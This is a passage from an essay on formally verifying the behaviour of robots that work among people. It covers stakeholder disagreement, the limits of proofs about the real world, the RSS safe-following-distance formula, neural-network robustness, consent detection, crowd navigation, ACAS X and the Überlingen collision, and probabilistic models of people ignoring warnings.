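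*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to handle disagreement while the robot operates. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and software turns them into arguments that can defeat one another. An argument is acceptable if the software rejects every argument that defeats it. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule and do not permanently rank any stakeholder above the others.

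Their example is a smart speaker in Norway that stores voice recordings and picks up signs of a grave danger to society. The law requires the manufacturer to obey it and to follow the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation. The household wants privacy, but also wants the device to report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants to collect data without permission when there is a danger. The advisor goes through four steps and can stop once the conflict disappears:

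| Step | What the advisor considers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each party's norms separately | each party's preferred duty conflicts with the others' |
| 2 | all the arguments together | either collect data and report, or protect privacy |
| 3 | arguments that combine different parties' norms | three incompatible sets of duties |
| 4 | rules about which party has priority | obey the law, follow the GDPR and report |

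In step 4, the law has priority over the manufacturer because the device collects data, and over the household because there is a danger. Without the danger, the household would have priority over the law. Liao and colleagues prove that the duties in any acceptable set of arguments are consistent with one another. They also design step 4 so that no party can gain priority merely through its own disputed reading of the situation.

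The weakness is that Liao and colleagues take the priority rules as given. If the household had priority over the law during a danger, the same procedure would make the speaker protect privacy and report nothing. The disagreement about what the speaker should do becomes one about who writes the priority rules. Liao and colleagues can reply that these rules are explicit and that the advisor needs them only as a last resort. In a variant where the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, step 3 resolves the conflict without them. This is an advantage over a hidden ranking, but some conflicts remain even after step 4, and the paper leaves open what the robot should do then.

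A more modest approach is to verify only what all the parties accept. In the care home, the robot might follow the resident with its camera and also block the doorway. All three groups would presumably consider this worse than only following her. Engineers could prove that the robot never chooses an action when all three groups prefer the same available alternative. This property doesn't require a collective ranking, but it also doesn't tell the robot which of the three original options to choose, so critics can fairly call it weak.

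Defenders can point out that most of a robot's work involves no dilemma. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan argue that many people care less about hard dilemmas than about basic competence, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. In *Ethics and Trust*, a seminar report by Fisher, List and colleagues, the philosopher Thomas Powers similarly proposes starting with conventional rules that people already accept in a particular setting, and adding rules when a new capability threatens a value such as privacy. This seems the best starting point for verification, as long as people agree on the formula and not just on a phrase such as "respect privacy".

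Another option is to let users choose for themselves within limits. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, note that engineers can verify that settings left to the customer do not violate more general principles. If R(s) is the robot with setting s, the claim to prove is:

R(s) ∥ E ⊨ φ, for every permitted setting s

Here φ contains only the shared limits, so users can disagree about everything else. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) tested such a design in simulation in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*. Users rate in an app, from 1 to 5, how much precedence the robot should give to people in different circumstances. In their example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a toilet, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Bob gives 5 to people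 with small children and 4 to elderly people, so by his own values Alice should go first. Alice's scores also favour her, by 4 + 3 = 7 to 2, so the robot stays with her. If the profiles do not lead to agreement, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served. The law overrides both profiles.

One person's setting can still affect somebody else. If a resident allows the robot to film in her room, it may also film her roommate. Designers could limit such settings to matters that affect only the user, but they would have to decide which matters those are, and there may be few in a shared room.

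Finally, designers could treat the disagreement as uncertainty about which moral view is right. One decision rule scores every action under each view, multiplies the scores by the probability that the view is correct, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose that each group's view in the care home is equally probable, so that the probabilities do not affect the order and one can simply add the scores:

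| Robot's action | Residents' view | Relatives' view | Staff's view | Total | Total with relatives' scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let her go alone | −1 | −10 | −5 | −16 | −26 |
| Follow with camera | −5 | −1 | −10 | −16 | −17 |
| Block the doorway | −10 | −5 | −1 | −16 | −21 |

The actions tie at first. Doubling the relatives' scores makes the robot follow her, as the relatives want. But the views have no obvious common unit, so the doubling might reflect a stronger moral claim or just a different scale. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) rescaling views that have no common unit so that their scores have the same variance, which restores the tie here.

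Engineers could prove that a program follows this rule and that its choice does not depend on exact probabilities. With the original scores, if the residents' and staff's views are equally probable, the robot follows her whenever the relatives' view is more probable than either. This result helps people who disagree about the exact probabilities, but they still have to accept the scores and the rescaling.

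### Fair procedures and right results

In these approaches, whether the procedure treats people fairly is a separate question from whether it leads the robot to do the right thing. Formal methods are well suited to the first question once people have defined fairness. Engineers can check, for instance, that swapping the names of two groups never changes the outcome, or that the procedure respects unanimous preferences. In 2009, the computer scientist Tobias Nipkow published computer-checked proofs of Arrow's theorem.

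A check of this kind could expose a flaw in the negotiation between Alice and Bob. The robot presents one user's claim and accepts it if the other user's profile ranks it above that user's own claim. Suppose both are generous, with Alice giving precedence to elderly people and Bob to people with children. If the robot presents Alice's claim first, Bob's profile accepts it and Alice goes first. If it presents Bob's claim first, Bob goes first. A model checker would quickly find that the order of presentation determines who goes first, if somebody specified that it should not. Liao and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, that a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

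Arrow's theorem applies here too. No method can meet all of his conditions, so designers have to choose which kind of fairness to prove, and people may disagree about that as well.

The second question, whether the result is right, is harder because a proof needs a specification of "right", which is what people disagree about. Even a fair procedure, such as a vote among the Moral Machine's players, could produce a bad result, such as a car that discriminates by age. One can exclude such results by placing certain rights beyond the vote and proving that no vote overrides them, but somebody has to choose those rights.

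In the seminar report edited by Fisher and colleagues, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that certification can create trust in a process, but not trust that a robot shares its user's values. This seems right for contested values, although a user who has inspected a verified list of rules has some evidence about the robot's values.

Whether a specification is legitimate also depends on who had a say in it and whether they can change it later. Formal methods can help a little with this. In temporal logic, "G (complaint → F review)" requires that a review eventually follows every complaint. Engineers could prove that a complaints system satisfies this formula, but not that the reviewers will take the complaints seriously.

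### People who never agreed to anything

Many people who meet a public robot have had no part in any of these procedures. Zeng and colleagues call passers-by and others who merely share a space with a robot "incidentally copresent persons". Charisi and colleagues name three groups who need assurance about a robot's ethics: designers, users and regulators. Bystanders are not on that list, so they depend on regulators to represent them.

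The designs above leave out the norms of some people the system affects. The robot that negotiates between Alice and Bob serves registered customers, so a stranger who needs help has no profile. Liao and colleagues believe that people who just share an environment with a system should have some say in its behaviour, but the parties in their smart speaker example are the law, the household and the manufacturer, so a dinner guest whom the speaker records contributes none of the norms.

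A specification can protect bystanders who were never consulted. For example, it can require a cleaning robot to give way to every person it detects, customer or not, and engineers can prove this like any other safety property. Justifying the robot's presence is harder. The average answers in Zeng and colleagues' survey were favourable in both countries, but that does not mean everyone consented, and people who would refuse the robot still have to share the pavement with it.

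## What happens to a proof when the world differs from the model?

When the world differs from the model, a proof is still valid but gives no reason to expect the robot to behave well, as with the patient who crawled under the light beam. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much this weakens verification. The best study of verified software found almost all of the software's faults where the proved parts meet something unproved. In a robot that works among people, this boundary includes the software that recognises whether somebody is in distress or has agreed to something.

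### The moon over Greenland

In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that proving the software correct would have prevented the false alarm, because the proof would have relied on the same model of the sky, which left out the moon.

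Smith distinguished the relation between a program and a model from the relation between the model and the world. Proofs concern the first, and Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the second. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that a program and a specification agree. Simulations have the same limit, since a simulator is another model. In one of his everyday examples, some traffic lights change when a sensor under the road detects metal, but a bicycle often doesn't contain enough metal to trigger it.

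Designers can add the moon or the bicycle to a model once they know about the problem. But Smith argued that they cannot add everything, because a model is useful only if it leaves out most of the world. He concluded that "there will always be another moon-rise". This is a convincing argument against complete guarantees, but it does not show how often the omissions matter. A model of a hospital corridor can safely omit the colour of the walls, for example. Smith accepted that proofs are useful as insurance on top of experience in real use.

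Designers who cannot predict what people will do may specify a system's internal actions instead of its effects. Smith objected to this approach, which some roboticists later adopted. He argued that designers then prove that the program sends a certain signal, when what matters is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. The proofs by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues about a robot's stored "beliefs" are open to the same objection, although the researchers acknowledge this limit.

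The philosopher James Fetzer made the stronger claim in *Program Verification* (1988) that completely reliable verification of how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract structure, but a running program causes physical events in a machine, which people can know about only through fallible observation.

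Fetzer's article drew many angry letters and a few careful replies. The logician Jon Barwise summarises them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier and two colleagues argued that the gap between an electronic logic gate and the function that describes it is too small to matter, and that if such gaps ruled out useful models, physical science would be impossible too. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that advocates had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had overlooked the value of a proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

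Barwise regarded verification as applied mathematics, which is as trustworthy as the evidence that its models fit the world. This evidence is good for computers, so he considered Fetzer too pessimistic. But he distinguished a correct program from a correct computer system, which also has to do its job among real users. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling those users, which might require including their beliefs, desires and physical abilities.

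McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, made a similar distinction for a program that directs aircraft to land. One specification covers what the program tells the pilots, given its inputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and whether there are aircraft outside the system. McCarthy pointed out that safe landing can also be proved, within a mathematical theory of all these things.

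Barwise and McCarthy have the stronger argument. Fetzer's objection applies equally to a pocket calculator and a care robot, so it cannot explain why people should trust a proof about the calculator more than one about the robot. Barwise's account can, because engineers have excellent models of circuits but poor models of people.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several computers and keeps them consistent. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging and ordering updates, which programmers often get wrong. The researchers read and tested the code, searching for more than eight months for bugs, including protocol bugs. They found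 16, none of them in the protocols.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its users | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | after the prover crashed, an IronFleet tool reported that any program was correct |
| Specifications | 2 | a check in a Chapar example tested a condition that was always true |

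Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Another was less visible. Verdi's server restores its data from a saved file after a crash. If the operating system could not open the file for a temporary reason, such as a shortage of memory, the server continued as if the file did not exist and answered requests as though it had never stored any data.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The program did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this requirement. A tablet-dispensing robot with the same gap in its specification could pass verification and still give a double dose when a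 request is repeated.

The study is also good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems and offer a plausible explanation, which is that a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code contains an error and the specification or the tool contains a matching one.

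Smith was therefore right about where the faults would be, but most were fairly easy to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that automatically detects 13 of the 16. This works because people know how networks and disks fail, so a tool can imitate a lost message or an interrupted write. A count of bugs also doesn't show which ones hurt people. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

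Robots have more of these boundaries, and the physical ones are harder to simulate. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Engineers had formalised 20 requirements for it, and some appeared to be met in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed limitations of the hardware.

### How far behind should a car drive?

Driving is a good test of whether physical assumptions can support a proof, because much of it depends on speeds and distances. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, argued that road tests alone cannot establish safety. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes a thousandth as many deaths per hour as human drivers do, and that the miles would have to be driven again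 after any change to the planning software. They proposed a set of provable driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During this time the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

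Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared (m/s²):

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time, at its original speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 |
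| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Required gap | | 43.2 |

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at b or harder after its response time. The proof divides time into safe and dangerous periods. Every dangerous period begins at a safe gap and ends without a collision, either because the gap is safe again or because the rear car has stopped. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved a version of this in *Slow Down, Move Over*, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that can handle continuous motion. They showed that the rear car always has enough room to stop before the point where the front car would stop. The theorem covers every speed and every way of driving within the limits.

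But the result is sensitive to the numbers. In each row below, one assumption is wrong and the car still keeps the "safe" gap of 43.2 metres:

| What is different | Gap needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48.2 m | 5.0 m |
| The rear car's worn brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 62.4 m | 19.3 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 68.2 m | 25.0 m |

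In the first case, the rear car could hit the stationary front car at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h. Braking at 10 m/s² is quite possible. Koopman, Osyk and Weast write in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but that new tyres or brakes can increase a car's braking power.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and that the rear car cannot know the exact limit. A higher assumed limit, B, is less likely to be exceeded but requires longer gaps. With no limit, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic. They therefore want regulators to set the values. This is sensible, but it makes the "safe distance" depend partly on how much risk a society accepts to keep traffic moving.

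Koopman and colleagues also found a collision that the formula fails to prevent. Suppose the rear car has the better brakes, with b = 8 and B = 4, and the other numbers stay the same. The formula then gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well before the front car's stopping point. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car begins to brake, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid hitting the front car before it can stop. The 2017 proof assumes that b is smaller than B, but this condition appears only in passing and not in the statement of the result. Strauss and Mitsch list it among the assumptions of their computer-checked theorem.

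Ice, slopes and bends also change how well a car can brake. Koopman and colleagues argue that a car designed always to allow for the worst conditions would keep such long gaps that few people would want it. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, with a separate proof for each where possible. The car then has to identify which set it is in, with some probability of error.

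### From "no collision" to "not at fault"

Even with the right numbers, RSS does not guarantee that a car will avoid every collision. A car surrounded by others cannot prevent one of them from hitting it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states that nobody can ensure future safety without making assumptions about other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore replace "never be in an accident" with "never cause an accident". They base this on the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. If all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

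It is often impossible to prove that a ground robot will never collide with anything, because a person or another machine can always run into it. In *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer therefore prove a weaker property called passive safety. Under this property, the robot avoids collisions by stopping, and if a collision happens anyway, the blame falls on whoever was still moving.

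Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge problems with this rule. If a robot drove quickly onto a railway track and stopped in front of a train, the train would be at fault under the rule. On a road, a driver hit from behind is at fault if they cut in, but not if the driver behind fell asleep. These crashes can look identical at the moment of impact, so the model has to record what happened earlier to determine fault. In open spaces without lanes, two robots that turn suddenly may collide even though neither is at fault under the rules.

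There is a good case for fault-based safety on roads, because it makes a proof possible and matches how people already drive. Traffic would slow to a crawl if drivers did not rely on one another to follow the rules. If every avoidable collision were someone's fault, and everyone always behaved faultlessly, there would be no avoidable collisions.

The concession is much larger in a care home. Suppose a resident with dementia walks into a stationary robot and breaks her hip. The robot has satisfied passive safety, under which the collision is the resident's fault. Few people would accept this, because she cannot be expected to look out for robots, and the robot's owners knew that when they put it in her corridor. A better specification would require the robot to stay out of the way of people who might fall over it, but a proof would then need assumptions about how those people move.

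### What a proof about a neural network covers

The following-distance proof also assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors statistically. They want at least two independent systems to detect each object, because systems that fail independently will rarely fail together. By their calculation, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one death per billion hours. The calculation depends on the failures being independent, but bad weather could affect several sensors at once.

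Most modern sensing relies on neural networks, which learn from examples to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the label "person". Engineers can prove things about a trained network because it is a mathematical function. For an image classifier f and an image x, the usual claim is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

This property is called local robustness. It means that small changes, including ones an attacker has chosen, cannot change the label.

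A toy classifier shows how such a proof works. It takes two inputs, p and q, each between 0 and 1, and outputs "distress" if the score 2p − 3q + 1 is positive. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the score is 1. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the score can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. It stays positive, which proves that the output is stable. If each input may change by up to 0.25, the score can fall to −0.25, so the claim of stability is false.

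Real networks are much harder to check because they contain many simple units that switch on or off depending on the input. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete for a common type of network, so the time required probably grows exponentially in the worst case. They verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Newer tools calculate bounds on a network's output for many combinations at once, and can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually against changes to an image that people would barely notice. In 2026, the large models that interpret speech and scenes can have billions of parameters, far too many for exact verification.

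A statistical method called randomised smoothing scales better because it only has to run the network, not analyse it. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used it on a large standard set of photographs and obtained correct and provably stable answers, with high statistical confidence, for 49% of the test images. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest change the guarantee allowed was only about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

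The main limitation of a robustness proof is that a stable answer may be wrong, and this would remain true even if proofs covered larger networks and larger changes. If a network labels a grimace as a smile, a robustness proof shows that it will also mislabel every very similar image. A classifier that answers "no distress" to every image is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only images close to those that engineers have checked, and an image of a patient in new lighting or under a blanket may be far from all of them.

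Engineers can prove more when a network's inputs have a clear meaning. The aircraft networks received distances, angles and speeds, so Katz and colleagues could check, for example, that a network advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Engineers verified networks that divide its sonar images into regions. People can at least establish independently where a pipe is and compare that with the network's answers.

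### Why consent has no formula over pixels

A specification for a consent detector would have to define, for every possible recording, whether the person in it consents. No one knows a formula that defines even "a person is on the floor" in terms of pixels, so engineers use thousands of examples labelled by people. People can usually agree on those labels because they can see whether someone is on the floor. Consent is harder to label because it also depends on what the person knows and understands, and whether anyone has put pressure on them.

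Suppose a care robot asks two patients whether it may send a video of them to their doctor, and both nod. One understood the question, but the other misheard it and thinks the robot is offering tea. If the two recordings are identical, any test of understanding that uses only the recording gives the same result for both patients, so it is wrong about one of them. More sensors or a longer recording would distinguish some such pairs, but not a pair that differs only in what a relative said yesterday in another room.

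Distress is more visible than consent, but it has a similar problem. Parkinson's disease can make a person's face less expressive, so a patient in severe pain may look calm. A network trained on the faces of healthy people could miss the pain, and a robustness proof would not reveal the mistake.

Developers can at least measure how often a detector is wrong. Suppose engineers prove "whenever the robot registers distress, it calls a nurse", and the detector recognises 95% of real episodes. The robot then fails to call in 5% of episodes without breaking the proved rule. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce this figure but cause more false alarms. If the robot checks once a minute and one check in a thousand is a false alarm, it will call a nurse for no reason about 1.4 times a day, and nurses with several such robots might start to ignore the calls. The measured error rate may also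 not apply to the robot's patients if they differ from the people in the test.

Another option is to replace consent with an exactly defined signal, such as pressing a button marked "yes". Engineers can prove that the robot never sends a video unless somebody has pressed the button, provided the button works. This is much better than guessing consent from faces. But a patient who misheard the question may also press the button, and a patient who wants to consent but cannot move her hands cannot press it.

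## Can people be modelled well enough to prove anything about them?

Engineers can prove useful things about a robot that works among people, but first they have to decide what the people in the model may do. If they allow anything physically possible, the proof covers everybody, but the robot may have no safe way to move. If they restrict people's actions or assign probabilities to those actions, the robot can do its job, but the guarantee depends on people behaving as the model assumes, and their behaviour can change, sometimes because of the robot.

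Engineers can model a person in three ways. They can allow the person any action at any moment. They can add constraints that the person always obeys, such as following an instruction within five seconds or never walking faster than two metres per second. Or they can treat the person's actions as random, with probabilities estimated from data. They often combine these approaches. In the corridor model, for example, a person could enter the doorway, leave it or do neither at each step, but could not enter after the robot had read the beam.

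### A person who may do anything

A proof that allows people to act in any way needs no model of their psychology. It holds for children, thieves and people having a seizure, as long as the model includes their movements. However, a robot bound by such a proof may be unable to cross a crowded room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can walk at up to two metres per second in any direction, and that the robot may only enter places that nobody else could have reached by then. Each person could be anywhere within four metres of their starting point after two seconds, and within eight metres after four. In a canteen with a dozen people, these circles soon cover the whole floor, and the robot has no permitted move. It may stand still only if the rule excuses a stationary robot, as passive safety does.

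Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010. They were working on navigation rather than formal proof, but the difficulty is the same. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that better predictions of where people will go cannot solve it. Even a planner that knows exactly which path every person will take has to find a route through the gaps between these paths. Each additional person fills some of the floor, so the best remaining route can only get worse, and in a dense enough crowd no route remains. Uncertainty about the paths makes the gaps smaller still.

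This can happen in a sparse crowd too. If a few friends walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to send the robot around them, even if they would let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that planned this way hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each of them and then makes combinations of paths less probable if they bring two of them close together. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by

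1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is roughly how closely pedestrians pass each other, and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.40 at distance h, and almost 1 at three times that distance. The most probable combinations are therefore those in which everyone's path bends a little, and the robot follows its own part of the most probable one.

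Trautman compared several planners in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, in 488 runs at busy times. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Ignoring people's willingness to move aside can therefore make a robot less safe, because it can lead to abrupt evasive manoeuvres.

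These results are measurements, not a proof. Trautman's planner predicts that people will cooperate until it detects otherwise, so the robot goes around a person who doesn't step aside if there is still time. He rejected a simpler model in which everybody gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. But a proof that holds for every possible person would have to cover somebody who deliberately blocks the robot wherever it goes, and with that person in the model the robot freezes again.

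### Pilots who follow instructions

Aviation shows how much engineers can prove by restricting what people do. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) identified conditions under which this advice is safe and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that they guarantee safety. If an encounter meets the conditions and the pilot follows the advice, the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

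The theorem requires the pilot to respond within a set delay, usually five seconds for a first instruction. The pilot must then accelerate upwards or downwards at a set minimum rate, usually a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity), until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The other aircraft must fly in a straight line.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their conditions with the table from which ACAS X takes its advice. The table comes from a probabilistic model that penalises near-collisions heavily. The model also gives each warning a small penalty, because pilots would not accept constant interruptions. The table covers 648 billion situations, and checking them took a cluster of computers about eight days. The researchers counted the situations in which the table's advice failed their conditions, even allowing for a later correction, but different advice would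 have met them.

The count depended heavily on how the pilot was assumed to behave. With a five-second delay, it was 31.6 million if the pilot flew almost steadily during the delay. It rose to 898.7 million if the pilot could accelerate up or down at half of g during the delay and later respond more strongly than advised. Many of these situations may be harmless, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. But some of the advice was bad. In one situation, the two aircraft would have passed safely if both had kept going, but ACAS X advised one pilot not to climb, and obeying would have caused a near-collision unless the advice changed in time. The development team found the same flaw in simulations and began correcting it.

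Assuming that pilots always follow the system's advice is reasonable here, even though they sometimes don't, because advice that would endanger an obedient pilot is bad advice however real pilots behave. The proof is less useful for estimating how many collisions the system will prevent, which depends on how often pilots obey.

The requirement that the other aircraft fly straight was easier to relax. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats an encounter as a game between two pilots. The other pilot may manoeuvre in any way within a limit on acceleration, perhaps out of confusion. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if the encounter starts in a safe region, the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. They need the limit because a much more agile aircraft could force a collision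 whatever the first pilot did. This is a useful compromise between assuming that a person may do anything and assuming that they behave predictably, but the pilot with ACAS X must still choose the right manoeuvre.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Pilots do not always follow such advice. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes how the air traffic controller noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Learmount reports for FlightGlobal that,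 seven seconds after the TCAS advice, the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which may have confirmed the Tupolev crew's decision.

Jeannin and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch that guarantees a minimum vertical distance between two aircraft if TCAS tells one to climb and the other to descend. TCAS gave the two crews over Überlingen such instructions, but the proof helps only if both crews follow the advice. A model that contains only the aircraft, their pilots and TCAS also leaves out the controller, who also gave instructions.

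The Tupolev's crew had some reason to be unsure which instruction to follow. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also criticised the air navigation company for tolerating a single controller working at quiet times of night while a colleague rested.

Even the Boeing's crew would not have met the requirements of the later theorem about ACAS X. They switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the instruction to descend, within the five allowed. But BFU's figures show that vertical acceleration changed by only about 0.1 g, and the theorem requires at least 0.25 g. A pilot who barely met the requirements would reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute about eight seconds after the instruction, and the Boeing took about fourteen. Yet FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*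 describes its pilots as the only people involved whom the investigators did not criticise. The theorem's assumptions can therefore exclude even competent pilots who follow instructions.

Training people can make assumptions about their behaviour more accurate. According to FlightGlobal, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol holds that instructions from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, take precedence over almost everything except dangers such as hitting the ground. Airlines can train pilots to follow that rule, and regulators can check that they do. A hospital can likewise train its nurses to work with a robot, but it can do little to train patients and visitors, who may meet the robot only once.

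### People as probabilities

Probabilities allow for people who sometimes do the wrong thing. Suppose that a robot carries hot soup through a ward and gives two warnings before it turns a corner, a chime and then a spoken message. Harm occurs only if a person ignores both. All the numbers in this example are invented. The specification is

P≤0.01 [F harm]

which means that the probability of harm in one encounter is at most 1%. If people ignore each warning 5% of the time, independently of the other, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM would confirm that the robot meets its specification. A few months later, people have heard the chime hundreds of times without any soup coming near them, and they ignore each warning 30% of the time. The risk is now 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, which is 36 times as high, although nobody has changed the robot.

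Independence is also doubtful here. A person who misses the chime because they are wearing headphones will probably miss the message too. Suppose that people who ignore the chime ignore the message 80% of the time:

| People in the ward | Ignore the chime | Then also ignore the message | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the robot, warnings independent | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Used to the robot, warnings independent | 30% | 30% | 9% |
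| New to the robot, warnings linked | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Used to the robot, warnings linked | 30% | 80% | 24% |

If the warnings are linked, the robot fails its specification from the first day. Measuring each warning separately would not reveal this, because each could still fail 5% of the time overall.

Engineers can make the guarantee more robust by proving it for a range of probabilities. If people miss the warnings independently, the risk stays within 1% as long as they miss each one no more than 10% of the time, a limit the hospital can monitor. But if everyone who misses one warning also misses the other, the limit falls to 1%, so the hospital also needs to record how often people miss both.

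Kress-Gazit and colleagues name three difficulties in modelling people: specifying what good interaction is, allowing for how people and robots adapt to each other, and allowing for variation among people. Habituation to the warnings is an example of adaptation. Adaptation can happen at several speeds, since a person may be more tired in the evening than in the morning and may gain or lose abilities over months. The robot may adapt too, for instance by sounding its chime more often when people ignore it, which could make them ignore it more. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that such feedback between drivers may explain why countries have different driving cultures.

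Variation among people matters even if nobody changes. Suppose that 90% of the people in the ward ignore each warning 1% of the time, while the other 10%, perhaps because they are hard of hearing, ignore each one 41% of the time. The average is still 5%. But even if the two warnings are independent for each person, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

This is almost seven times the 0.25% estimated from the average, and people who are hard of hearing face a risk of about 17%. A single model of a typical person would leave out this difference, and the guarantee would be least accurate for the people who need it most.

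### People who trust a robot too much

The warnings fail when people give a robot too little attention, but people may also give it too much. A designer might rely on people's own judgement as a backup, assuming that they will stop following a robot once it has plainly gone wrong. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested this assumption in a staged fire.

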